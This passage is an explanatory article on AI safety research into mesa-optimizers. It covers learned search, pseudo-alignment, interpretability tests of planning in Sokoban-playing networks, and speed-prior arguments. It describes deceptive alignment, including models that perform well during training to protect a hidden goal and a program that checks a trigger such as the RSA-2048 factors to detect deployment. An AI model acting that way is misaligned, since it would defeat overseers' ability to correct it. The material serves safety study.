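# Design choices proposed to discourage mesa-optimizers in trained networks

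## What a mesa-optimizer is and what a designer can change

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model, usually a neural network, that itself searches for outputs that score well on some objective. That objective may differ from the one engineers trained the model on. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They took it from *mesa*, which they describe as Greek for "below" and the opposite of *meta*, because the search runs one level below the training process that produced it.

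Researchers have proposed several ways to make such search less likely, or less dangerous where it arises. A designer can penalize a network for computation, limit how many operations it performs in sequence, reward only short-term results, train on a narrow range of tasks, move the search into a planner outside the network, or build the network from parts that people can inspect. How well these methods work depends on what counts as search and on why training would produce it.

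### Search inside a trained network

Training a network is a search, usually by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters in small steps so that its outputs score better on a training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a process the base optimizer. The resulting network may not do any search itself. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a popular introduction, gives the example of a network that labels photographs as cats or dogs by processing features of the image, without comparing plans for finding the answer. But training could also produce a network that generates options, evaluates them against some criterion and selects among them. This procedure is called learned search, a network that runs it is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion is its mesa-objective.

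On this definition, internal structure makes a system an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does no searching; its designer did that. Two networks can give identical outputs on all the training data, one by search and the other by applying many rules of thumb, so good performance does not reveal which kind of network training has produced. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger gave this as a reason for defining optimizers by their mechanism. The two networks may behave very differently on new inputs. Which one gradient descent finds depends on its biases, such as a bias towards simple programs, and these are hard to discuss without describing the programs.

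The definition assumes that one can identify a criterion inside the network. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the web version of the paper's second part, suspected that capable trained systems will resemble people, who have broad abilities but no single objective that they pursue everywhere. The paper explicitly assumes that search brings a coherent objective, and leaves open whether a coherent objective requires search. So a design might remove search in the strict sense but leave messier goal-directed behaviour.

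A mesa-objective can differ from the training objective because training mostly checks outputs. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so reaching something red would earn the same rewards. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the doors, in which case it is robustly aligned. If it instead navigates just as skillfully to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned, meaning that its mesa-objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not beyond it. The agent might also fail to find its way at all, which is a more ordinary and usually less worrying failure.

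Deceptive alignment is a special case of pseudo-alignment in which a model does what training rewards in order to protect a different objective from change. The paper's example is an agent that runs five episodes in a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training covers only the first two episodes, and a visit to B during training triggers an update that makes the agent go to A from then on. An agent that heads for B at once therefore gets there once, while one that goes to A twice and then to B gets there three times. The example assumes that the agent has all this information. In practice, according to Hubinger and colleagues, a mesa-optimizer would need an objective that extends across parameter updates, some model of the training objective and of the selection under way, and an expectation that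 the threat of modification will end. They consider all three necessary, so a design that reliably removed one of them would rule out deceptive alignment without ruling out search.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) predicted mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes planning inside a recurrent network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) applies the concept of mesa-optimization to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word.

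### Why search is a risk before its objective comes in

Hubinger and colleagues list unintended optimization as a safety problem separate from pseudo-alignment. A powerful search can find extreme actions, far from what the programmers had in mind, because those actions score highest. The concern is greatest when the objective and the search procedure still work in the real world, outside the task.

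This risk would remain even if a mesa-optimizer's objective matched the training objective perfectly, because training objectives usually capture what people want imperfectly. If the training objective is slightly wrong, a network of fixed responses may only repeat the sort of behaviour that scored well in training, while a network that searches can find new ways of scoring well, including ways that exploit the error. The paper therefore suggests that if designers could keep search out of a system entirely, they might also be able to tolerate some flaws in the training objective.

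Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, put the objection to Hubinger that a lookup table with the same outputs as a dangerous search would be just as dangerous. Hubinger thought training was very unlikely to find such a table, because it would have to store the results of complex searches even for situations that never came up in training. That seems right for a literal table, but it is less reassuring for a large network whose rules of thumb generalize to new situations. A designer who has removed search still has to ask how the remaining rules behave in those situations.

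### A model of when search pays

The paper treats the choice between stored responses and search as a question of where to spend effort. It measures effort in bits: one bit of optimization halves the set of candidates, so picking out one candidate in 1,024 takes ten bits. Training has $P$ bits to spend, an amount roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The environment consists of $N$ task instances, each of which needs its own policy. The network can supply $x$ bits by searching when it runs, and building a network capable of that uses up $f(x)$ bits of the training budget. The rest, $P - f(x)$, goes into tuning the network's responses, and training has to spread it over all $N$ instances. Search works on whichever instance is at hand, so each instance gets the whole of $x$. The optimization applied to each instance is then

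$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x,$$

and the model assumes that training arrives at the value of $x$ that makes this sum largest, with $f(x)$ never exceeding $P$.

The paper puts no numbers into the formula, so the values used here, $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, are invented to make the arithmetic easy. With ten instances, the best $x$ is 5, which gives 1,002.5 bits per instance compared with 1,000 without search, so search adds little. With 100 instances, the best $x$ is 50, which gives 125 bits per instance compared with 100. Up to $N = 200$, the best $x$ is $N/2$ and search adds $N/4$ bits per instance. Beyond that, the whole training budget goes into building the search.

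Several of the proposed designs amount to changes in this formula. A penalty on running time, which Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize would disfavour search, acts like a penalty on $x$. A limit on serial computation acts like an upper bound on $x$, and narrower training lowers $N$.

| Design | Bits of search, $x$ | Total bits per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 instances, no restriction | 50 | 125 | 100 |
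| 100 instances, charge of half a bit per bit of search | 25 | 118.75 | 100 |
| 100 instances, search capped at 10 bits | 10 | 109 | 100 |
| 10 instances, no restriction | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |

The total in the second row leaves out the penalty, which steers training but does not reduce the optimization that each instance receives. Halving the search with this penalty loses 6.25 of the 25 bits that search had added, while the cap removes four-fifths of the search and loses 16. Going from 100 instances to ten cuts the gain from 25 bits to 2.5. It also raises the total, because training can do more tuning for each remaining task, but the formula does not count the developer's loss of the other 90 tasks.

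These results depend heavily on the shape of $f$. The paper notes that a search algorithm may bring no benefit until a large part of it is in place, which would make it hard for gradient descent to reach. A crude way to represent this is to require a fixed number of bits, say 2,000, before the first bit of search. With 100 instances and no restriction, search still scores higher than tuning alone, by 105 bits to 100. The best network that searches scores 86.25 after the half-bit charge, and 89 under the cap. Both scores are below the 100 bits available from tuning alone, so the two restrictions, which only reduced search in the table, would now eliminate it. The paper offers no estimate of $f$, and without one a designer cannot use the model to predict which of these cases to expect.

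### What the model assumes and leaves out

Even the unit of measurement is uncertain. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* asked how many times gradient descent halves the search space. Someone replied with a suggestion to find the fraction of all parameter settings that do at least as well as the trained network, then count the halvings needed to reach that fraction. They admitted that the size of a continuous space is not well defined.

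The assumption that every instance needs a completely distinct policy matters more. Another reader pointed to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that did well on many tasks using a single prediction policy. If 100 tasks fall into ten families that each share a policy, the relevant $N$ is ten and the pull towards search is weak. The authors concede that $N$ depends on how one divides an environment into instances, so the number of training tasks is a poor estimate of it.

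The model also assumes that building a search takes the same amount of optimization whatever the value of $N$, because search is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere. A reader called this plainly false because efficient search needs knowledge of its domain, and many hard problems become easy only for a program that exploits their particular structure. The authors replied that the amount does vary, but less than the amount of optimization that different environments demand. The assumption matters because if $f(x)$ in the illustration grew in proportion to $N$, starting from its value at ten instances, the best $x$ would stay at 5 and the gain at 2.5 bits for any number of instances, and narrowing the tasks would do nothing to discourage search.

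Adding the two terms together implies that a bit of tuning can always replace a bit of search. In the comments on Hubinger and colleagues' forum post, one participant made a similar claim, that rules of thumb alone can reach any level of performance. Another answered with a ten-turn game. In each turn, a player adds the letter A or B to a string, and a cryptographic hash function scrambles the result. The first bit after the last turn decides who wins. Computing ahead, rather than following rules of thumb, seems to be the only way to play this game well. The first participant then limited the claim to "realistic" tasks but could not define them.

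The formula omits one source of learned search, which is training's tendency to favour compact programs. A general method for solving mazes can have a shorter description than the list of turns through a single long maze, so a strong enough preference for short descriptions could produce search even when $N$ is 1. Hubinger and colleagues warn that their formula "makes many questionable simplifying assumptions" and offer it as a sketch of how diverse environments could favour search. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that compression, diversity and task complexity make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems. The formula alone does not support that conclusion, but it does show which quantities would have to change for a restriction to work.

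The formula does not capture some proposals. A short-term training objective changes the goal of a search, but $x$ measures only the amount of search, so fifty bits aimed at the next move count the same as fifty bits aimed at the next decade. Modular or transparent networks change what people can observe, which the formula does not represent. An external planner contributes optimization from code that programmers wrote. One could add its bits as a third term, but a constant term would not change the best $x$. The paper's expectation that hard-coded search reduces the need for learned search makes sense only if additional optimization brings diminishing returns, which the formula does not include.

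### Three aims that go by the name of prevention

Some designs aim to produce a network with no learned search. These include penalties on computation, narrow training tasks, and an external planner, to the extent that the planner leaves the network nothing to search for. A table that stores a separate answer for every input has no learned search, but few useful systems could take that form.

A designer may instead accept learned search and limit its reach. A cap on serial computation limits how many options a network can consider before it answers, and a short-term objective is meant to limit how far ahead it evaluates consequences. The ten bits of search left under the cap in the table meet this standard but not the stricter one. Ten bits are enough to pick one action out of about a thousand, so whether they are harmless depends on what those actions are.

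Transparent and modular designs are meant to make the search visible, without necessarily weakening it, so that people can find the criterion it uses and object to it. This helps only if people are reading the computation that determines the output and someone can act on what they find.

A network can pursue a short-term objective through a long, unreadable search, or plan years ahead through a readable one. Evidence that a design has achieved one aim is therefore little evidence that it has achieved the others. The absence of search is particularly hard to demonstrate. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no general and precise definition of an optimizer, and that the limited interpretability of neural networks made it hard to judge whether any given model was one.

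## How to test whether a network has learned to search

A designer who claims that a penalty or an architecture keeps a network from learning to search needs a way to test for it. Researchers use four tests. They give the network more computation when it runs, without retraining it, and check whether its results improve. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to read future actions or candidate plans from the network's activations. They edit those activations to see whether behaviour changes as it should if the network acts on the plan. They also try the network on new problems, too many for it to have memorized the answers.

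The best evidence comes from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent must push every box onto a target in a small walled grid and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes a recurrent network trained to play it, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The DRC has a memory laid out like the board, and the most studied version runs its three layers three times before each move. The network had no built-in planner or model of the game and learned only from rewards for playing well, yet it solved 99% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty.

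### Extra computation at run time

Guez and colleagues delayed trained networks' first move in a level by up to ten steps. The board stayed the same during the delay while the network kept updating its memory. On medium-difficulty levels, which a smaller trained network had failed to solve in ten attempts, the success rate rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not improve. This test takes the least effort of the four because nobody has to interpret the activations.

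The gain fits with search, but the extra steps might just give information more time to spread across the board. The simpler network is a poor control because it was a weaker player, and even a larger version of it solved only 74% of ordinary levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence that the network uses the time to plan. It reports a 4.7% gain from six waiting steps in a retrained network with the same architecture. On the levels that this network solved only after waiting, without the wait it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

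A network can also fail this test and still search, if the search finishes within the normal computation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a DRC whose single layer runs nine times per move. Five waiting steps let it solve only 0.8% more medium levels, yet Bush and colleagues used probes and edits to find plans in it that influenced its moves. A ResNet cannot use waiting steps at all, because it processes each board in a fixed sequence of layers and carries nothing over from one step to the next. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks, and the plans they read from it became more accurate from layer to layer through the first part of the network.

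Theory also suggests that a transformer can look far ahead with few layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a graph-searching transformer that has a look-ahead horizon of $1 + 2^{k-3}$ with $k$ layers, or 9 with six layers and 129 with ten. The paper proves that gradient-based training can find this solution, given carefully chosen examples of step-by-step reasoning.

The size of the gain from a forced wait also doesn't measure how much a network searches, and a designer could easily mistake a shrinking gain for a decline in search. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million of about two billion training steps. On medium levels it later shrank slowly, while the network's overall success kept rising. They speculate that the network had become better at judging when to think. An agent that already paces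 to give itself more time may also benefit less from a forced wait.

### Reading plans from the activations

Looking for plans directly requires guessing what the network would represent if it were planning. Bush and colleagues guessed that the DRC would represent, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for each. They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000.

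A powerful enough probe could compute the plan itself, so the researchers kept theirs small. Each one had 160 parameters and took as input only the activations at a single square. Probes trained on the raw picture of the board did far worse, so the information came from the network's own processing. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar probe could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

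Predicting an agent's moves is not enough to show that it searches. An agent that always goes to the nearest box is also predictable, and a probe might detect that habit rather than a plan. A plan that the network forms and then drops is stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues show levels in which the DRC first represents a short route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one when the short route turns out to be blocked. When they made the network wait for five steps, its represented plan increasingly matched its later play over the 15 extra rounds of computation. This links the gain from waiting to the plan, although the evidence for rejected routes comes from selected examples.

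The opposite error is to probe for the wrong thing and find nothing. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans. The agents had no web access and did not see the findings of Bush and colleagues, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 parts. The best system recovered 8.33 of the 11 on average (76%) and did better on the probing results than on the editing results. Other systems recovered between 6% and 19%, apparently because they settled early on unsuitable things to probe for. Several of them would have missed the planning if they had been auditing a network that was supposed not to search.

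*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that the hidden states of language models mainly support the next few steps of their reasoning rather than all of it. This is evidence against the kinds of long plans its probes were designed to detect, but a model could store a plan in some other form.

### Editing the plan

If a network uses the plan that a probe reads, changing the plan should change what the network does. Bush and colleagues tested this on 200 levels where the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. The unedited agent took the short one. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short path, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. When they added random patterns of similar size instead,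 it did so in about 30% of cases.

They did the same on 200 levels with a short and a long route for a box. The edits worked in 56% of cases at the first layer and 81% at the third, compared with only 4% for random patterns. In some examples, the researchers also saw the rest of the represented plan change to fit the edit.

These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult standard levels and adjusted the strength of each edit. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later paper by an overlapping group of researchers, did not use probes. It examined the network's memory channels one by one and found that many directly mark the squares from which a box or the agent will move in a given direction. It reports edits to these channels on 10,000 moves. The table compares the results. An edit counts as successful if it produced any of the alternative moves that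 the researchers tried. The F1 score combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of actual cases that the probe finds.

| Information in the activations | Probe's F1 score (%) | Successful edits using the probe (%) | Successful edits to the channels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 20.7 | 53.2 |
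| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 15.1 | – |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 13.2 | – |

A probe can therefore read information quite accurately even if the network makes little use of it, at least in the form the probe found. But a weak result may also come from a poor edit, as the row for the agent's direction shows. The success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2% once the researchers knew where the network stored the information. Even 53.2% is probably too low, because the agent's path matters only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

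A high success rate for edits can also mislead. The most effective edits in *Path Channels*, which worked 99.7% of the time, were to channels that hold only the next move. Any network that acts must represent its next action somewhere, so changing it isn't evidence of planning. An edit is good evidence when it alters a later part of the plan and the earlier moves change to suit. Deleting information can also provide evidence. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that hold routes reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels tested.

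Results from language models also show that a model may not use information that researchers can read from its activations. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) covers three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In all three, probes could read information about later text from larger models' activations at line breaks. But swapping activations between runs showed that only some models used such a site to shape what they wrote. Tests of this kind can miss planning, however. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), methods that edit the model's main stream of activations worked for factual recall but found no planning in rhyming text. This was probably a false negative, because splitting the activations into finer features did reveal planning.

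Written reasoning needs the same check, because text that looks like deep search may contribute little to the choice of move. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), language models played four-in-a-row and wrote out possible continuations before moving. Once the researchers accounted for how many alternatives the models considered, how far ahead the models looked explained none of the differences in performance.

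### New problems

The remaining test rules out a stored table of answers. Guez and colleagues trained the DRC on 900,000 levels, and also on smaller sets of 10,000 and 1,000. With 10,000, the standard DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a small version with one layer and one pass per move, the gap was 33.5 points. They also tested both versions on levels with seven boxes instead of the four used in training. The standard DRC's performance fell by 3.5%, and the small version's fell by 18.5%.

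Success on new levels is weak evidence for search because rules of thumb can generalize too. A plain convolutional network in the same study solved 92% of unseen levels. It may also have learned to plan, or rules of thumb may be enough for most levels, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. Failure is just as ambiguous, since a search may have a limited range. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the DRC to larger boards and tested it on a series of zigzag mazes. It solved every maze up to 15 squares on a side and none beyond that, however long it waited. *Path Channels* reports that the network solved a level 40 squares on a side once the connections that lengthen routes were made 1.4 times as strong. The planning method could handle a larger board, but its signals had been too weak to sustain long routes.

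### One network, two verdicts

The four tests do not settle what counts as search. Taufeeque and colleagues define it much as Hubinger and colleagues do, as considering full or partial plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search in this sense. They could not find a value attached to each plan. The number of waiting steps a level required was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it.

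*Path Channels* analyses the same trained network and calls it a mesa-optimizer. Its case rests on the connections between channels, which the authors traced through four stages:

- The network marks short pieces of route next to boxes and targets.
- Other connections lengthen these pieces square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
- Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it, so that an alternative can take over.
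- Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The last stage was tested on a level with two equally good routes. The network normally settled on one within a couple of steps, but when the connections between the competing channels were cut, both routes stayed active. Four other networks trained from different starting points had the same kinds of connection.

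This looks like generating options and selecting among them, but it is less clear whether the network evaluates them. *Path Channels* treats the strength of the activations along a route as the route's value, but that strength does not reflect the route's length, even though training penalized the agent 0.1 for every step. The network usually selects shorter routes because they connect to a target sooner. This process would count as search under a loose definition, but might not under one that requires an explicit score for each plan. The choice of definition matters for judging a design, because under the strict one a designer could claim to have prevented search in a network that had always planned this way.

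### Comparing matched networks

Testing one network may show that it searches, but it cannot show that a restriction prevented search, because the network might not have learned to search even without the restriction. To show that it did, a researcher would train networks with and without the restriction on the same task, match them on performance, and run all four tests on both groups.

The networks being compared must be matched on skill because planning develops along with it. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the DRC after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better their probes could read plans from a copy, the more extra levels it solved after waiting. A restriction that only slowed learning would probably make plans harder to find at any point in training, so without matching it would appear to have prevented planning.

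One way to match the groups' performance is to stop training the unrestricted networks early, but they may not have learned to search by then. Giving the restricted networks more training or more parameters avoids this problem but takes more compute. If they still cannot catch up, the experiment has measured how much the restriction reduces competitiveness, but it remains unclear whether the same performance is possible without search.

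The researcher should choose a definition of search before training anything, and should confirm that the tests detect search in the unrestricted networks. If they don't, a negative result in the restricted networks means little. The researcher should also use separate probes for each network, because a restriction might change where a plan is stored without removing it. Several networks of each kind are needed, because a difference between one restricted network and one unrestricted network could easily be due to chance. Suppose the tests found search in all three unrestricted networks and in none of three restricted ones. If the restriction had no effect, chance would divide the three positive results this way one time in 20. With five networks in each group, the figure is one in 252.

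No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison, although one could exist under another name. The closest work is an appendix in which Taufeeque and colleagues compare the DRC with a ResNet. The two networks were not matched in performance, since after full training the DRC solved 76.6% of medium levels and the ResNet 59.4%. The ResNet has no memory between moves, but a probe could still read its plans, predicting box moves with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the DRC's 86.4% on a harder set of levels.

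Published success rates suggest that a ResNet and a DRC can be matched for performance. The ResNet at the end of training and the DRC a quarter of the way through training both solved 97.9% of ordinary test levels. But they solved 59.4% and 66.6% of medium levels, respectively, so a researcher would have to match them on the levels used to test for search.

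## The argument for penalizing running time

The argument for penalizing a network's running time is mainly theoretical, since nobody appears to have run a matched comparison. A search can have a shorter description than the answers it finds, as in the earlier example of a single long maze, but it has to find them again each time it runs. Training could do that work beforehand and leave the results in the network as rules of thumb. A time penalty would favour these rules over the search because they take less time to run. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected a time penalty to disfavour mesa-optimizers, and a penalty on a program's length to favour them.

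The argument assumes that training can do the work beforehand. It can for tic-tac-toe, because simple rules give perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues doubted that it could for chess. The best chess programs of 2019 combined learned rules of thumb with a tree search written by programmers, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something similar to play well. On a task like that, a time penalty might weaken the network's play long before it removed the search.

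### Time, size and depth

*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) introduced the idea for a different purpose, predicting data. It builds on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which favours data that a short program can generate, however long the program runs. A speed prior also takes the running time into account. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) showed that a variant can predict sequences whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. Computing the variant itself takes doubly exponential time, so nobody could train a network with it directly, and any penalty used in training is a rough substitute.

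Alignment researchers use "speed prior" for several penalties that behave quite differently, which Evan Hubinger distinguishes in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). One penalizes the number of steps a program takes. Others apply to Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates without loops, and penalize either the total number of gates (the circuit's size) or the number of gates on the longest path from input to output (its depth).

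| What the penalty counts | A table of stored answers | A search that tests many candidates side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of a program | Cheap, because looking up an answer is quick | Expensive, because the program tests one candidate at a time |
| Gates in a circuit | Expensive, because every stored answer needs gates | Expensive, because every candidate needs its own gates |
| Gates on the longest path | Cheap, because depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers | Cheap, for the same reason |

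The last row is a problem for attempts to discourage search by penalizing depth. Suppose a circuit tests about a million candidates ($2^{20}$) at once and finds the best by a knockout tournament. It needs about a million copies of the testing circuitry, but the tournament lasts only 20 rounds. A penalty on size would strongly discourage this search, while a penalty on depth would hardly affect it.

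A penalty on program steps also has to be combined with a penalty on program length, because infinitely many programs finish within any given number of steps and running time alone cannot define a probability for each of them. The designer then has to decide how much weight each penalty gets. Penalizing circuit size avoids that choice because the number of gates is already a kind of description length. Hubinger points out that nobody knows whether the resulting balance between length and running time is the right one for safety.

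The designer must also choose whether to penalize average or worst-case running time. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, argues that penalizing computation during training disfavours deceptive programs, since deception itself takes computation. A limit on worst-case time has this effect only on the hardest inputs, because easier ones leave time for deception. A penalty on average time would apply to easy inputs too.

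### The smallest circuit that does a task

Hubinger and colleagues stated the argument in its purest form when they conjectured that neither the shallowest nor the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. They called this conjecture speculative, and it looks too strong because some problems are themselves searches. For example, a method that repeatedly steps downhill seems hard to beat if the task is to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function that the user supplies. The hash game described earlier is another likely exception, since playing it well seems to require computing ahead.

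In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano had asked more narrowly whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. He used this term for a program with its own goals that does its task well only because this serves those goals, and he worried that such a program might stop doing so when circumstances change. He suspected that the smallest circuit could not be a daemon. If a daemon goes through complex reasoning to decide whether it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and have the answer "yes" built in, so it could never decide otherwise.

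This intuition is hard to prove. The obvious method is to take any daemon and show how to remove its unnecessary reasoning, but the parts of the computation may be tangled together, or in the extreme case cryptographically obfuscated, so that no efficient procedure can produce the smaller circuit even if one exists. Christiano also thought the question mattered little in itself, since realistic training strongly favors simple programs. He valued it as an easier version of more important problems.

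Hubinger gave a counter-argument in 2019, which he also outlines in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. It goes as follows:

1. Take a large set of tasks that come with their own data, such as classifying an image according to a set of labelled examples. A table of answers grows with every task, while a learning algorithm can stay the same size.
2. With enough tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a given average score will therefore contain a learning algorithm. It searches for a policy that suits the task at hand and then runs that policy.
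3. The circuit as a whole has to be small, but nothing requires the policies it finds to be small or fast. A quick search will tend to return whatever is easiest to find, which is probably a simple policy, and a simple policy for a hard task may be deceptive.
4. Suppose that this happens on at least one task. Now merge all the tasks into one that begins by drawing an original task at random. The smallest circuit for the merged task is deceptive whenever it draws the bad one.

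The last step is the only one with a proof. If $V_i(\pi)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ on task $i$, and there are $n$ tasks, its score on the merged task is

$$V^*(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}V_i(\pi).$$

Requiring a score of at least $B$ on the merged task is thus equivalent to requiring an average of at least $B$ on the originals, and the same circuit is the smallest in both cases. A reader noticed that this reasoning doesn't depend on any fact about deception or search. It would work for any property that the smallest circuit might show on one task in a set. The merging shows that if a set of tasks can produce the problem, a single task can too, but the argument that some set does produce it rests on the earlier informal steps.

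Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disputed the claim that the smallest or fastest program would need to learn. He argued that people use machine learning because they cannot write a good image classifier directly, and that a direct program would be faster if they could find it. The fastest program might identify the task and run a hard-coded policy for it. Shah added that if deceptive reasoning is removed as superfluous, any search should be replaced by its result for the same reason. Hubinger answered that a giant table would be far too large to be the smallest circuit, and that even on speed alone, if there were enough bowl-shaped functions, looking one up could take longer than descending it. Shah accepted that a table would not work for unlimited inputs, but still expected a combination of very good rules of thumb to beat learning.

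Hubinger has the stronger argument when the circuit receives the data only as it runs, because nobody can hard-code a policy that depends on examples not yet seen. But the circuit need not search over policies. It could compare the new image with each labelled example and copy the label of the closest match. It is unknown whether the smallest circuit for a rich set of tasks would do something like this or search over policies.

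If the outer program contains its own search, penalizing the outer program's running time gives no protection against what the inner search finds. Hubinger notes that simplicity penalties may have the same weakness, since the simplest search procedure need not prefer policies that are simple by the same measure. One possible fix is for evaluators to reward a model for using penalized search internally, as its developers did, but nobody has shown that the preference would carry over.

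### Storing a fact or working it out again

Christiano's intuition compares a daemon with a program that has no such goals. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) instead compares three programs that all search, and asks which of them training would prefer if it charged for both length and time:

- The honest program stores a goal that matches the training objective well on the training tasks, and pursues it.
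- The simple deceptive program stores only a very simple goal of its own. In each episode, it works out that it must do well in training to achieve that goal later, and then works out what training rewards.
- The fast deceptive program stores both goals, along with a test for whether it has left training. One such test is whether the factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen for being extremely hard to factor, have become available. Until then, it behaves like the honest program.

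The fast deceptive program contains everything in the honest one and adds a test and another goal. It is both longer and slower, so neither charge could favour it. The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one because it does not store what training rewards, but it is slower because it has to rediscover this every time. Write $\Delta \ell$ for the bits it saves, $\Delta t$ for the extra time it takes, and $w$ for the charge per unit of time. Training then prefers the honest program if

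$$w\,\Delta t > \Delta \ell .$$

The argument depends on whether storing a fact takes less computation than rederiving it. The post's author guesses that it does, because finding a fact by search means considering several wrong candidates first. As evidence, the author cites computer chess, where a few years of human work on better rules of thumb have been worth an exponential increase in computing power.

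Whether a penalty on running time favors storing a fact or searching for it can depend on how efficient the search is. One common speed prior penalizes a program by its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its steps, so one extra bit counts as much as a doubling of time. If we ignore the length of the search code and all other running time, and count one step for each candidate tested, storing a 20-bit fact has a penalty of 20, as does finding it by brute force among $2^{20}$ candidates. A search with a good rule of thumb that needs only $2^{12}$ candidates has a penalty of 12, so the prior favors rederiving the fact over storing it.

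Including the omitted search code would reverse that result, because any real search procedure takes more than eight bits. But a program can use the same procedure to find many facts. If it needs a hundred such facts on every run, storing them takes 2,000 bits. Finding them one after another by brute force takes about 105 million steps, whose logarithm is only 26.6, which leaves almost 2,000 bits for the search code. This penalty on running time is so mild that it mostly favors short programs, which are the ones expected to search.

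A designer could give the logarithm more weight. For the single fact, storage would beat the rule-of-thumb search once the weight exceeded 20/12, or about 1.7. A designer could also make the penalty proportional to the number of steps, as a ponder cost does. The table compares the two penalties for the search that tests $2^{12}$ candidates per fact, with the proportional penalty set at one bit per 100 steps.

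| Facts the program may need | Facts used in each run | Cost of storing | Cost of rederiving, logarithmic charge | Cost of rederiving, proportional charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 12 | 41 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 18.6 | 4,096 |
| 100 | 1 | 2,000 | 12 | 41 |

The proportional charge favors storage in the first two cases. In the last case, where a run uses just one of the hundred facts, it favors rederiving, because the program is charged for storing all the facts but for rederiving only the one it needs. To favor storage there, the charge would have to be nearly 50 times higher, at about one bit for every two steps. So the more varied the situations a network may face, the harsher a time penalty has to be to favor stored answers.

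The author's guess about storage is therefore plausible for a fact that a network uses constantly, and the training objective may well be such a fact. Hubinger raises a different difficulty in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. A deceptive model with a memory could work out the training objective once and then look it up, which would take very little time to penalize. If the model keeps the result in its weights, it loses the saving in length that made it competitive. If it keeps the result in a separate memory that lasts across episodes, it incurs almost no penalty, and *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* concedes that a speed prior may then have no effect.

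The comparison has two other limits. It covers only which finished program training would favor, and the post deliberately leaves aside a model that picks up a wrong goal early in training and later protects it. The honest program is also still a mesa-optimizer, so a penalty that worked exactly as intended would make learned search less often deceptive but no less common.

### The pull towards cheap proxies

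The honest program's goal need only match the training objective on the training tasks. A time penalty may make the goal match less well on other tasks. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest way to do this is to clean the floor, so the robot scores well, but when it later finds a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil.

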